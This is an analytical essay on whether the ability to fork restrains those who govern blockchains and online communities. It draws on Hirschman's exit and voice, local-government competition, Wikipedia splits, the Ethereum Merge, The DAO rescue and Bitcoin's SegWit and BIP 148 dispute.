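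Users pay for the ledger even where miners make no profit. In the model, miners spend everything they receive on computing power. No monopolist takes a profit, but much of the money goes on electricity.

### When easy forking splits a community

The same ease of copying can divide people who would be better off together. Abadi and Brunnermeier add to their model users who dislike forks as such, perhaps because they think nobody should tamper with the rules. Everyone ends up on the same chain if this dislike is weak compared with the network effect, but the community splits if it is strong enough.

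Suppose membership of a community of 1,000 is worth 100 to each person, and membership of a smaller group is worth proportionally less. A fork offers better rules, worth 50 to each user, but 400 people dislike forks so much that each would lose 120 by joining one. The other 600 leave. They gain 50 from the new rules and lose 40 from the smaller network, so each is 10 better off. The 400 who stay lose 60 each. In total, the leavers gain 6,000 and those who stay lose 24,000.

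This case qualifies Fogel's belief that people will compromise to avoid a fork because it is usually bad for everyone. Here the fork is good for the majority, who have no reason to hold back unless they care about the minority or the minority can offer them something. The right to fork has restrained whoever set the old rules, but it has left 400 people worse off.

### Towns, land and what can't move

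The idea that competition for members can restrain a government is older than software. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Charles Tiebout described households choosing among towns much as shoppers choose among goods, with each household moving to the town whose taxes and services suit it best. He mainly wanted to explain how towns could match their services to what people wanted, but the same reasoning suggests that a town will lose residents if its taxes are too high for the services it provides.

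In *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions: Does Tiebout Need Politics?* (1981), Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz asked whether residents' ability to move to another town is enough to restrain local governments. They concluded that politics is needed too, because residents who leave can't take their land with them.

Suppose two towns provide identical services costing $2,000 per household a year. One taxes each household $2,000 and the other $3,000, and officials in the second town waste the extra $1,000 or keep it. Tenants will live in the second town only if the rent is $1,000 lower. Once it is, no tenant has a reason to leave, and the officials go on collecting the money. The landowner bears the loss. She can sell and leave, but the buyer will pay less because of the tax. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra $1,000 a year forever lowers the price by $20,000.

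The officials can't raise the tax without limit, because lower rents discourage building and leave the officials less to tax. In Epple and Zelenitz's model, competition between towns reduces what governments can take, but never to zero, however many towns there are. Landowners who want to recover what governments still take have to use politics.

Supporters of the right to fork can reply that code and ledgers, unlike land, can be copied. If the landowner could copy her plot into the cheaper town, officials in the expensive one would have no leverage over her. A coin holder is nearly in that position, because her balance appears on both chains after a split.

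The reply works for anything whose whole value lies in the record, but not for a record of something outside the ledger. Abadi and Brunnermeier distinguish owning a house (having one's name on the deed) from possessing it (being able to live there). Copying a land registry produces two sets of deeds but no new houses, and if the two registries later name different owners, someone with the power to evict people has to decide between them. The same problem arises with Tether, a digital coin that, according to Alston and colleagues, its issuer claims to back with reserves. A fork would duplicate the coins but not the reserves, so the issuer would have to choose which coins to honour. This would give it far more influence over the outcome than an ordinary holder has.

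Berg and Berg extend the idea of forking to whole societies. They argue that political institutions are in effect open source, since nobody owns the common law or the idea of a parliament. Their main example is colonial Australia, which they describe as a successful fork of Britain. The colonists could copy British courts without taking anything from Britain. Land is a problem for this example too, because the colonists could not copy it. They took it from the Aboriginal people who lived there, who had no say in the new institutions. Berg and Berg call this dispossession devastating.

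Software and blockchain communities have their own equivalents of land, such as trademarks, exchange listings, and mining machines that work with only one kind of chain. The credit registry example shows how much these could matter. If a copy preserves $20 of the $30 that an average user would otherwise lose, the old registry can still charge $10.

### What the view predicts

If the right to fork is restraint enough, we would expect governing bodies to make concessions before a split, or to avoid proposing changes that would provoke one. Forks over governance would be rare, and those that happened would come from misjudgment or from disagreements so deep that at least one side preferred to part. Governing bodies would also take little from their members beyond what it costs to run the community.

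Forks are also rare where the threat is empty, so how much leaders extract is better evidence of restraint than how many forks occur, particularly when comparing communities that differ in how much leavers can take. Suppose two similar projects publish their code under the same licence, but a company owns one project's name and the members jointly own the other's. If the threat of a fork restrains leaders, the company should be able to charge more, or ignore more complaints, than the leaders of the second project. If leaders extract just as much where members can take everything with them, something other than the threat of a fork is limiting how much they extract.

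## The view that the threat fades as a community grows

People who leave a community can't copy its name, and as the community grows, it acquires other things they can't copy. A new blockchain has almost nothing besides its code and ledger, so a group that copies both gives up little by leaving. Ten years later, exchanges, lenders and issuers of digital dollars may work with the blockchain, and copying the ledger doesn't make them support the group's copy. On this view, the threat of a fork restrains those who govern a young community but loses force as other people build on what they govern.

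*Disruptive Secession Displaced* makes this case for cryptocurrency networks, using a record of forks and their dates and family trees of the largest networks' code. It argues that the difficulty of leaving a network comes from the network's own institutions. Companies invest in a network partly because they trust its decision-making, and their investments then make it harder for anyone to leave. Alston had already pointed out that a blockchain's designers can influence how hard it is to leave, but in this paper's account the difficulty increases even if nobody intends it to.

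Hard forks were common for a while. *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance* (Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa, 2022) cites a 2019 count of 16 more hard forks after Bitcoin Cash broke away from Bitcoin in August 2017. Some of these may have been attempts to make money rather than to escape bad governance. HackerNoon's *Towards an analytical discipline of forkonomy* (2018) described an emerging trend of coins that copied Bitcoin's ledger and had greatly inflated market values compared with coins that copied only code. Once that trend ended, forks would have become rarer even if leaving had become no harder.

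Any count of forks also has to separate splits from upgrades. *DeFi Lending During The Merge* (2023) reports more than twelve hard forks on Ethereum, but most were changes that almost everyone adopted. Ethereum Classic is the best-known rival chain to result from one.

### Where the cost of leaving comes from

Some investments are useful on only one chain. Most Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, so the chips are useless on a fork that abandons mining. A lending business on Ethereum is partly a computer program stored in the ledger, so a fork copies the program. But the program may rely on an outside company for current coin prices and on staff to fix its faults. The company and the staff have to decide whether to repeat that work for a chain with fewer customers.

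A blockchain is harder to split when other businesses are built on it. According to *Ne touchez pas à eCash, vous pourriez perdre vos Bitcoins*, an article on the French cryptocurrency site Cryptoast, the developer Paul Sztorc planned to fork Bitcoin in August 2026 and call the new coin eCash. He had argued since 2017 for a change that Bitcoin never adopted. One objector was the company behind Rootstock, a separate ledger whose users lock bitcoin in a vault and receive tokens in exchange. If Bitcoin splits, the vault will hold two kinds of coin, and someone will have to work out who owns the new ones.

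RootstockLabs' *Forkdropping* warns that dividing the vault might require a hard fork of Rootstock and months of planning, because the hardware that guards such coins may never reveal its keys. If nobody divides it, some users could deposit coins that exist only on Bitcoin and withdraw coins valid on both chains, taking other people's share of the eCash. RootstockLabs has a business to protect, but the difficulty it describes is real.

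Issuers of dollar-backed tokens, or stablecoins, have more direct power. A fork copies the tokens but not the reserves behind them, so an issuer such as Tether has to choose which chain's tokens to honour, and those on the other chain become worthless.

The damage then spreads through the losing chain. Suppose a borrower has pledged $150 worth of coins for a loan of 100 tokens. On the losing chain she can buy 100 tokens for almost nothing, repay the loan and take back her coins, leaving the lender with worthless tokens. If a trading pool holds both coins and tokens, the first traders to arrive can swap tokens for the coins. Much of the chain's lending and trading could fail on the first day, however good its new rules are.

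An issuer wants to be where its customers are, which limits its choice of chain. If 95% of users favour one chain, the issuer's announcement will change little. If users are evenly divided, it could decide which chain most of them choose, because each wants to join the others and the announcement shows where they are likely to go. An issuer can also make leaving easier by issuing new tokens, backed by new reserves, on the fork. *Blockchain consensus mechanisms and fragmentation* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that issuing the same token on several chains reduces the friction between them but creates new dependencies on trust and governance.

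Exchanges make a similar choice. They hold coins for many customers, so after a split an exchange holds both sets. It decides whether to pass on the new coins, whether to let customers trade them, and which coin to sell under the old name. Many newcomers will buy whichever coin has the familiar name, so the choice of name brings new money to one side.

Sztorc's plan shows how badly the founder of a fork may want the exchanges' help. Unless a fork prevents it, a payment on one chain can also take effect on the other, because both accept the same signatures. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) recounts that Ethereum's 2016 split exposed a weakness of this kind, and that identifiers tying a payment to one chain then became standard. Cryptoast reported that Sztorc meant to leave this protection out of eCash to push exchanges into listing the coin. An exchange that ignored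 eCash could then accidentally give it away whenever a customer withdrew bitcoin.

Trademarks and domain names are less visible obstacles to a fork. A trademark's owner can object when a rival uses it, and whoever controls the community's web address chooses which software to offer there. Users who take no interest in the dispute will mostly install that software.

All this weakens the threats that ordinary members can make but strengthens those of a few companies. The governors of a large network may be able to ignore 10,000 angry users and still have to listen to two token issuers and an exchange. Those companies will protect the users only where their interests coincide.

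### The Merge and the miners who refused it

On 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators. Validators deposit coins, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of writing the next block of the ledger. The miners lost their income from Ethereum, and some of them organised a fork that would still use mining. Chandler Guo, a prominent miner, led the best-known effort, which produced a chain called EthereumPoW, or ETHPoW.

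Everyone who held ether, Ethereum's coin, was to receive the same number of new coins, called ETHW. *DeFi Lending During The Merge* reports that ETHW began trading at about $97 on 9 August, before the coin existed, and had fallen to about $45 by the time of the Merge. The fork also duplicated two leading dollar tokens, USDC and USDT (Tether), but the copies were worthless.

*Disruptive Secession Displaced* uses the Merge to illustrate how companies around a network make a split harder when they coordinate on a change. The worthless tokens fit that account well. But the miners were also weak because Ethereum no longer needed them, which would have hurt them even if every issuer had supported both chains.

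*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) describes how validators replaced Ethereum's miners. The validators had been running a separate chain since 1 December 2020, earning rewards but handling none of Ethereum's transactions. Ethereum then switched over to them in less than 20 seconds. Its developers had removed their dependence on the miners almost two years before the switch.

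The developers had also postponed the Merge five times since 2017. The size and complexity of the work are enough to explain the delays, though one could read them as concessions to the miners, since each delay gave them more income.

The Merge is also a poor test of whether users can restrain abuse. It took away the miners' livelihood, but holders kept their ether and received a second coin. A change that cost most holders a tenth of their money would give far more people a reason to leave.

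### What people do instead of splitting

*Disruptive Secession Displaced* finds that dissatisfied groups now have other ways to get the rules they want. They can copy a network's code and start afresh, build a new network on top of the old one, or attach an existing network to a larger one. Each avoids the drawbacks of dividing a ledger and puts a different kind of pressure on the people who govern the original network.

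Starting a new ledger is easy, but its founders, like Litecoin's, have to attract users who own nothing on it. Those who govern the original community have to worry only if they wanted to keep those users.

Shin (2026), in *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, argues that validators need rewards to keep a blockchain reliable, and that users pay for those rewards through fees, which limited capacity keeps high enough. New blockchains with less demanding standards of agreement among validators then attract people who can't afford the old one. The old network's fees were already turning these people away, so their departure gives its governors little reason to change. The scattering of users also weakens the network effect that makes money useful.

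A group can stay on a blockchain and still write some of its own rules by building a network on top of it. This "layer-2" network processes transactions on its own computers and records the results on the base chain. Harvey, Saleh and Sverchkov report that most of Ethereum's transaction activity has moved to such networks. Their operators have some power over the base chain's governors, since a few large operators could agree to leave much more easily than thousands of users could. But a group that can set its own fees on a layer-2 network has less reason to argue about the base chain's rules.

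The operators' power also depends on how much the base chain needs them. BlockEden.xyz's *Great Zombie Chain Purge* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, says that the cost of a transaction on Ethereum's base chain fell from peaks above $0.50 in early 2025 to almost nothing by February 2026. By then, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin was reconsidering the case for layer-2 networks. Competition from these networks restrained the developers if it pushed them to make the base chain cheaper, but they might have done so anyway, in which case the networks are simply losing their main advantage.

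When an independent network becomes a layer on a larger one, it stops competing with that network and becomes a member of it. Its power to restrain the larger network's governors then depends on whether it can leave again. Suppose a small network is worth 50 to its users on its own and 80 as part of a larger one. If it could never leave, the governors might take 60 of the 80, leaving the small network's users with 20, so those users would be wise to stay out. If it could leave and get its 50 back, the governors could take at most 30.

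Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) make a similar argument about states. They show that a right to secede can allow very unequal members to agree on a federation that could benefit them all but that they would otherwise reject. Bednar's case against easy exit concerned members who cheat one another, whereas here the danger is that one member dominates the rest. The right to secede protects the small network only while it can leave without losing too much. If its users and suppliers come to depend on the larger network, the 50 they could once have gone back to will shrink.

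### How a supplier can take control

Ferreira and colleagues show how a company could exploit members who can leave. In their model, miners choose between two versions of a blockchain's rules, with votes in proportion to computing power. Few miners cast their own votes. A miner with a single machine might wait decades for a reward, so she joins a pool, a company that charges a fee, pays her a steady income and decides how to use her computing power. A pool with more than half of the total power wins the vote.

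Suppose a company makes mining machines and also runs a mining pool, and pools are voting on two versions of the rules. One version would make the coin more valuable, and the other would make the machines cheaper to produce. The company has a reason to charge low pool fees regardless of the vote, because low fees attract more miners, who buy more machines. Its pool therefore grows larger than the pool of a rival that sells no machines, and the company can use its pool's votes to support the rules that cut its own costs.

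Users can abandon the coin, which lowers its price and so the demand for machines. The rival pool can also cut its fees to win the vote. Ferreira and colleagues find that both restraints fail if the coin is valuable enough. Suppose that for every dollar of the coin's price, the rival earns $1,000 a month at its usual fee but only $950 if it cuts the fee enough to win, and that the better rules would add $10 to the price. The rival then earns more by cutting its fee only if the coin's price without those rules is below $190.

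| Coin price under the worse rules | Rival's income if it lets the company win | Rival's income if it cuts its fee and wins |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $104,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $959,500 |

The rival fights for the better rules when the price is $100 but not when it is $1,000. At the higher price, the fee cut costs it 5% of a much larger income, while the better rules still add only $10 to the price. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that more successful blockchains are easier to capture.

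That conclusion depends on the $10 staying the same as the coin becomes more valuable. If the better rules raised the price by 10% instead, the rival would earn $1,045,000 by fighting when the coin is at $1,000, and would fight whatever the coin's price. Rules that slow down payments, for example, would probably take more dollars off a valuable coin than off a cheap one. A supplier could still capture a blockchain in that case, but success alone wouldn't make capture easier.

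Miners could also move to the rival's pool, but no small miner has a reason to do so for the sake of the vote, since she can't change the result. If the company's pool has 60% of the computing power, a randomly chosen group would need a sixth of all the power to swing the vote by moving together. Even then, the group would move only if its members gained more from the higher coin price than they lost by giving up the low fees.

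Ferreira and colleagues have in mind Bitmain, a company that claimed about 74.5% of the world market for specialised mining machines in 2018. Its affiliated pools held about 30% or more of Bitcoin's computing power from October 2016 until early 2021. This gave it a great deal of influence but not necessarily a majority. Miners also don't always decide the outcome. In 2017, all of Bitcoin's miners supported a proposal called SegWit2x, but its backers dropped it because other groups disagreed.

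In the model, the winning rules bind everyone, so the losers can't continue under the old rules on a second chain. The model therefore doesn't test the threat of a fork. It shows only that a governing body may have little to fear from members who leave separately.

### A loose limit or none

Someone who trusts the right to fork can reply that the threat still restrains the governing body when leaving is hard. The governing body can take more from its members as leaving becomes harder, but there is still some amount that would make them go.

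This is true until a fork becomes worse for the leavers than giving up membership altogether. In the community of 1,000, a group of 600 could leave for a community worth 60 to each of them, with assets worth another 15 each. The prospect of a fork still limits what the governing body can take, though perhaps very loosely, as long as moving costs each of them less than 75. Above that, they would do better to quit with nothing, so the governing body need only worry about ordinary resignations.

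When governors take little from a community, a fork threat that limits them loosely looks the same as one that doesn't limit them at all. Telling the two apart would require cases in which leaving suddenly became much easier or harder, or in which the governors tried to take a great deal. Suppose a large token issuer promised to support any fork that attracted 30% of a network's users. If the network's governors then withdrew an unpopular fee, while those of similar networks without such a promise kept theirs, they had been able to charge the fee because leaving was hard. If they kept the fee, the fork threat might still limit them, but only at a level well above what they were charging.

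Extreme proposals could reveal such a limit. If governors planned to confiscate some members' balances, a researcher could record whether the governors backed down when members complained or only after exchanges and issuers offered to support a fork. If they backed down only after the offer, that would be good evidence that the threat of a fork had an effect.

The price of a planned rival coin could also help, because it shows how seriously traders take the threat. If governors usually back down when that price rises and proceed when it falls, the threat probably influences them. The Merge fits this pattern, since it went ahead after the rival coin, ETHW, lost more than half its value in five weeks. But Ethereum's developers had been preparing the change for years before anyone could trade ETHW.

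## The view that exit weakens those who stay

A governing body that dislikes criticism may be glad that its members can leave easily. Suppose the forum that raised its dues to $60 has a rule that 50 signatures force a vote, and that 60 of its 1,000 members follow the board's decisions closely enough to sign a petition. If 20 of those 60 move to a new site, the board loses $1,200 a year, or 2% of its income, but the remaining 40 can no longer force a vote.

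In a chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the journal *The Social Contract* reprinted in 1994, Hirschman describes voice as "fatally weakened" when a firm's most quality-conscious customers or an organisation's most valuable members leave.

### The critics go first

His best-known example is the public school. Suppose the school is free, a private school nearby costs $8,000 a year, and inspectors score schools out of 100. The private school scores 80. While the public school scores 70, a parent will move her child only if each point is worth more than $800 to her. If the public school slips to 60, every parent who values a point at more than $400 will move. At 50, the threshold falls to about $267. With each drop, the school loses the remaining parents who minded the decline most and would have been most likely to come to meetings and demand improvements. Its officials may welcome the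 drop in complaints, since their budget comes largely from taxes that the departing parents still pay.

A fork is like the private school in this respect. It offers better rules but requires a sacrifice, and the members willing to make it are mostly those who care about the rules. If a competitor demanded less of its members but was badly run, it would attract different people, and the critics would stay.

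Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. He concluded that losing revenue did not trouble the managers much, because the state would make up the difference, and that the customers with the most to complain about had already switched to trucks. Without the trucks, those customers would have had to fight for better railways. This explanation depends heavily on the state covering the losses, though. If the managers had lost their jobs when freight fell, competition might have improved the service, as economists expect.

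Frey and Schneider recall that Hirschman called an organisation that benefits from such departures a "lazy monopolist". Most of its customers have nowhere else to go, and the few who do are the fussiest and richest. According to *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, one advantage of voice is that it keeps organisations from getting rid of demanding customers this easily.

Exit can weaken voice only where voice would have achieved something. Heins (2020) traces Hirschman's interest in the subject to his youth in Germany. He and most other young Jews left after Hitler took power, and the community that remained was weaker without them. Hirschman later suspected that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* came from a repressed sense of guilt about this, even though he was certain that protest by then had no practical chance, no matter who stayed.

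Departures can also improve a community. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes and Population Loss*, a study of the English Wikipedia, argues that an institution can change from within as people who lose disputes become demotivated and leave, while the winners stay. Editors disagreed early on about what Wikipedia's neutrality rule required in articles on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Those who wanted a firm line against fringe claims won the first big disputes, their opponents gradually left, and later disputes became easier to win. Most readers will be pleased with the result, but the same process would have entrenched the other side if it had won the early disputes.

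### Forking in place of governance

Frey and Schneider argue that online communities rely on exit and affective voice because their software gives members few other options. An administrator can silence or remove a member, often without consulting anyone, but members usually have no procedure for voting a moderator out. They can press "like" or mute someone they find tiresome, which changes what they see but not the community's rules. If that isn't enough, they can leave and start again somewhere else.

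The new site will probably run on the same kind of software, so whoever sets it up will have the same powers as the old administrator. Members still won't be able to remove an administrator, so when they fall out with the new one, they will have to fork again or put up with it.

Frey and Schneider would rather give members the power to decide. They suggest rules that bind administrators too, elections for moderators, and petitions that take effect once they reach a set number of signatures. In Madrid, the city council promised to consider any proposal that 1% of the population supported on its website. Communities can also change their form of government without splitting. When the Python programming language lost its "benevolent dictator", its developers spent months considering replacements, then chose an elected board by referendum.

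Members may not use such powers. In 2009 Facebook held a vote on its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. That required about 60 million votes, but only about 600,000 were cast. Frey and Schneider list several possible reasons, including that people didn't know about the vote or disliked both options, so the turnout is weak evidence of whether members would vote on something they cared about.

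Their account also suggests that exit and governance are not simply alternatives. They cite historical work showing that rulers whose subjects could not leave were under little pressure to share power. If that is right, the possibility of a fork could give a governing body one reason to introduce elections, even though an actual fork would remove some of the people who wanted them.

Nathaniel Tkacz makes a different objection in a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), a collection of essays on Wikipedia. He writes that Fogel and others treat forking as a "safety net" that ensures the people who stay accept a project's government as legitimate. Tkacz replies that forking can do this only if the copy contains what people were fighting over. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text, but the project also includes its contributors, name, web address, servers, donors and prominence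 in search results, and people disagree about how much each matters. Anyone who treats the text as the essence of the project has already assumed that leaving the rest behind is no real loss.

So a person who stays may not consent to anything. She may just want to write where people will read her.

Tkacz accepts that the threat of a fork can influence leaders, depending on how good the reasons for it are, who makes it, and how many others support it. But he doubts that forking settles conflicts as neatly as its admirers say. When most of the Spanish Wikipedia's contributors left in 2002, the changes they wanted came only after those who had fought hardest for them were gone, so it is hard to tell how much the threat had achieved. He would rather use forks to study conflicts, because a fork brings out disagreements that people could ignore while they worked together.

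A fork can also deprive a community of expertise in later disputes. The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported that members of Wikipedia's highways project had used the encyclopedia's road articles to create a separate website. Readers can use both sites, but if those editors now spend their time on the new one, Wikipedia will settle its disputes about road articles without many of the people who know most about roads.

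### Concessions to those who can leave

Some members can leave much more easily than others. A programmer can set up a new forum in an afternoon, a rich member can pay someone to do it, and a newcomer has few friends to lose. Acey reports preliminary evidence of a similar pattern in Lagos and Benin in *Neighbourhood effects and household responses to water supply problems in Nigerian cities*. In neighbourhoods with more migrants and more households in rented flats, people with a poor water supply seemed more likely to turn to exit than to voice. Renters and newcomers have less reason to fight for improvements they may not be there to enjoy, although officials may also be less willing to listen to them.

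A governing body that knows who can leave only has to satisfy those people. Suppose only the 200 members who threaten to leave over the dues can actually leave, and the other 800 will pay a little over $60 if they have to.

| What the board does | Each of the 200 pays | Each of the 800 pays | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the 200 leave | nothing | $60 | $48,000 |
| Restores the old dues for everyone | $50 | $50 | $50,000 |
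| Restores them for the 200 only | $50 | $60 | $58,000 |
| Restores them for the 200 and charges the rest more | $50 | $62.50 | $60,000 |

The board's best option is to keep the 200 at their old dues and charge the others $62.50. Those who threatened to leave avoid the increase, and everyone else pays $2.50 more than if nobody had complained. The board can call the lower rate a discount for technical contributors. No members leave, and the 200 no longer have a reason to campaign against the increase.

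If the forum's rules required equal dues, the board could choose only between the first two rows. It would restore the old dues for everyone, and the 800 would each save $10 because other members could leave. So a fork threat can protect members who are unable to leave, but only if the governing body has to treat them the same as those who can. A transaction fee that applies to every user of a blockchain comes close to equal dues, while a private arrangement between its developers and a large exchange does not.

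Governments can often distinguish those who can leave from those who can't. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad. Workers couldn't move so easily and had less protection from taxes on their wages. The family didn't need to complain. A minority with that much leverage can bargain for favours as well as protection.

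### Loyalty as delay

Frey and Schneider quote Hirschman's advice that people should be able to leave an organisation, but that "exit should not be too easy or too attractive" as soon as things start to go wrong. Loyalty delays exit, which gives a member time to say what is wrong and mention that she may still leave.

The exit, voice and loyalty game can show how much loyalty helps. Suppose the government depends on a citizen and protesting lowers her payoff by 0.3, so that winning back what the government took is worth 0.7 to her. She would gain 0.9 by leaving if she had no attachment to the place, but attachment makes leaving less attractive.

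| What her attachment takes off the value of leaving | Value of leaving | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | She leaves without protesting |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | She protests, and the government gives way |
| 1.0 | −0.1 | She stays and says nothing |

Only moderate attachment helps a member. If she has none, she leaves before the government has a chance to keep her, and if she has too much, the government knows she will never leave.

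Delay is especially useful to people planning a fork, who need time to find one another and agree on what they want. Their preparations are also hard to hide. Hirschman noticed that the hippies of his day withdrew from American society to set up a "scene" of their own, and that they did so conspicuously enough for their exit to be closer to voice than that of the pioneers, who had simply moved on. The founders of a fork usually publish their reasons too, and people who stayed can see whether the new rules work. The old community therefore still benefits somewhat from its critics' opinions, although they are no longer there to sign petitions.

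The last row of the table is less convincing when applied to a whole population. People with no way out may have the strongest reason to organise. If a government makes water five times as expensive, people who have never protested before may join in until the government falls, because nobody can do without water. People who stay in one place for years also build the friendships and local associations through which protests spread. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together, and in Gehlbach's model, members decide whether to establish voice before the bargaining begins. Neither model can show that being trapped makes people more likely to organise.

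Together, these arguments suggest that members may have the least influence when leaving is moderately difficult. The most energetic members can leave, but too few do so to hurt the governing body, and those who remain don't feel trapped enough to organise. The forum that loses 20 of its 60 active critics is in roughly this position.

### When departures set off protest

Evidence is mixed on whether exit and voice replace or support each other. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) model voice as an informal understanding that a firm and its customers both keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. They find that this understanding is more likely to arise in concentrated markets, where customers have few alternatives. They tested the model on tweets to major American airlines and found more tweets when service got worse. Having fewer alternatives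 can therefore encourage complaint, although an airline's reason to respond is that it wants the passenger's future business.

East Germany led Hirschman to revise his view. He had tended to picture discontent as pressure in a boiler, where whatever escaped through exit was lost to voice. This picture fitted most of the country's history, when people who might have led an opposition could often end up in West Germany instead. But in 1989 emigration and protest, which had mostly been alternatives, grew together and brought down the regime. Hirschman (1993) describes a more complex relationship between exit and voice than previous studies had found.

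Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, explains the revolution through the effect of departures on collective action. Neighbours learn little from one person's quiet departure, but when thousands leave within weeks, those who stay can see how widespread the discontent is and be more confident that others will come to a demonstration. The departures removed potential protesters, but they brought out many more by giving this confidence to people who would protest only in a large crowd.

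How publicly people leave may therefore matter as much as how many leave. If the forum's 20 departing critics say nothing, the remaining 40 are ten signatures short of the number needed for a vote. They can still get the vote if those leaving explain why and persuade ten of the 940 previously uninterested members to sign.

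## What blockchain disputes show

Blockchain communities provide unusually good evidence of whether a threat to leave changed anything, because their members argue on public mailing lists and the ledger records which miners supported a change and when. Researchers can often see whether the governing body gave way before anyone left.

It is hard to say who governs a blockchain, because several groups can each sometimes stop a change that the others want. Developers write the software, miners produce the blocks, and people who run nodes (computers that check each block against the rules) choose which version of the software to install. After a split, exchanges decide which chain's coins to sell under the old name.

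### Ethereum and The DAO

In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Less than a month after it opened, an attacker took about $50 million, according to *Philosophical Foundations of Cryptocurrency Splits* (Kohn Faran and Granot, 2025). *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss at over $60 million.

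When an investor withdrew money, the program paid her before reducing her balance. The attacker's code requested the same money again each time a payment arrived, so the program kept paying without reducing his balance. With $100 in the fund, he could take out $5,000 in 50 requests.

Ethereum's developers could undo the theft only by changing a ledger whose entries were supposed to be permanent. Opponents argued that the program was the contract, and that investors who missed the flaw had to bear the loss. Some also thought undoing the theft would favour people close to the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development. Supporters, including Vitalik Buterin, replied that most investors were not programmers and could not have known about the flaw.

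The decision lay with the developers, who had to write the change, and with the miners and node operators, who had to install it. Coin holders could also vote in a poll of the kind Liu and colleagues call a "carbonvote", which weights votes by the number of coins behind them. Voters with most of the ether in the poll favoured a rescue, though most holders did not take part. Weighting by coins also gave The DAO's larger investors a big say in whether they would be refunded.

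The developers went ahead with new software that moved The DAO's ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. They kept the whole ledger, on which the attacker still owned his coins, but lost the Ethereum name even though they had kept the old rules.

There is little sign that the prospect of dissent changed the decision. The developers did leave the rest of the ledger alone, which one could read as a concession to people who wanted permanent entries. But rewinding the ledger to a point before the theft would also have cancelled everyone else's payments since then, so they had good reason to avoid it anyway. There was no obvious compromise on the main question, which was whether the attacker would keep the money.

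Ethereum Classic has survived without becoming much of a rival. By January 2025 it accounted for 0.9% of the two chains' combined market value, and Kohn Faran and Granot report that its share was still falling. They point out that nobody can close down an unsuccessful blockchain while it has committed supporters.

The split may have had more influence on later decisions. When a fault froze a large amount of ether in wallets made by Parity, the company asked for a similar rescue, and opponents warned of another split. Ethereum never adopted the rescue. Parity's case was also weaker, because there was no thief to stop and fewer people had lost money, so the memory of Ethereum Classic is at most part of the reason.

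### Bitcoin's block-size dispute

Bitcoin's dispute lasted longer and involved several threats at once. Bitcoin's blocks, which miners add about every ten minutes, could hold only one megabyte of transactions. As more people used Bitcoin, they waited longer and paid higher fees. Many miners and businesses wanted larger blocks. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the software that most nodes ran, feared that larger blocks would make the ledger too expensive for ordinary people to store and check, leaving the checking to a few big companies.

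The Core developers proposed a change called SegWit instead. It added some room to each block and made it easier to build faster payment networks on top of Bitcoin. Miners could show support by setting a marker in the blocks they produced, and SegWit would take effect if 95% of blocks in a two-week period carried the marker. A period has 2,016 blocks, so 101 blocks without the marker were enough to stop SegWit.

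| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | Rival software called Bitcoin XT offers 8 MB blocks if 75% of miners support them, but too few do |
| December 2015 | Core developers propose SegWit |
| 15 November 2016 | Miners can start signalling support for SegWit |
| 12 March 2017 | BIP 148 sets a deadline of 1 August for miners to support SegWit |
| 22 May 2017 | BIP 91 offers miners a way to adopt SegWit with 80% support |
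| 23 May 2017 | Companies announce the New York Agreement, which promises SegWit and then 2 MB blocks |
| June 2017 | The mining company Bitmain threatens a hard fork of its own |
| Late July 2017 | Miners activate BIP 91 |
| 1 August 2017 | BIP 148 takes effect, and Bitcoin Cash splits off |
| 24 August 2017 | SegWit takes effect |
| November 2017 | The agreement's backers cancel the move to 2 MB blocks, known as SegWit2x |

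(A BIP is a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, the standard form for suggesting a change.)

### The deadline of 1 August

A developer using the name Shaolin Fry set the deadline. His plan, *BIP 148* (Fry, 2017), was that from 1 August nodes running his software would reject every block without the SegWit marker. Supporters called this a user-activated soft fork, because node operators would enforce the new rule without waiting for the miners. Fry wrote that he hoped miners would adopt SegWit before the deadline, in which case the threatened split would not happen.

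The two sides of such a split would face different risks. Bitcoin Magazine's *Here's Why All Rational Miners Will Activate SegWit Through BIP148* explained that BIP 148 nodes would never accept the other chain, however much computing power it had. But ordinary nodes would accept BIP 148 blocks as valid, and nodes follow whichever valid chain has the most work behind it. If the BIP 148 chain ever overtook the other one, ordinary nodes would switch to it and discard everything the other miners had produced since the split.

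Miners earned 12.5 new bitcoins per block at the time. If the BIP 148 chain overtook the other chain after 300 blocks, the miners who had produced those blocks would lose 3,750 bitcoins. A miner could avoid this risk by setting the marker that signaled support for SegWit. This cost most miners almost nothing, but SegWit was incompatible with one use of ASICBoost, a technique that made mining more profitable, so some may have had more to lose.

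The threat was weaker than this suggests. Bitcoin Core's Gregory Maxwell wanted SegWit but opposed the deadline, and he urged patience on the developers' mailing list (Maxwell 2017, *I do not support the BIP 148 UASF*). According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a study of how Bitcoin's rules change, the BIP 148 software had minimal impact because major exchanges and other businesses stayed neutral or spoke against it. Without their support, few people would have been willing to buy the coins that BIP 148 miners produced.

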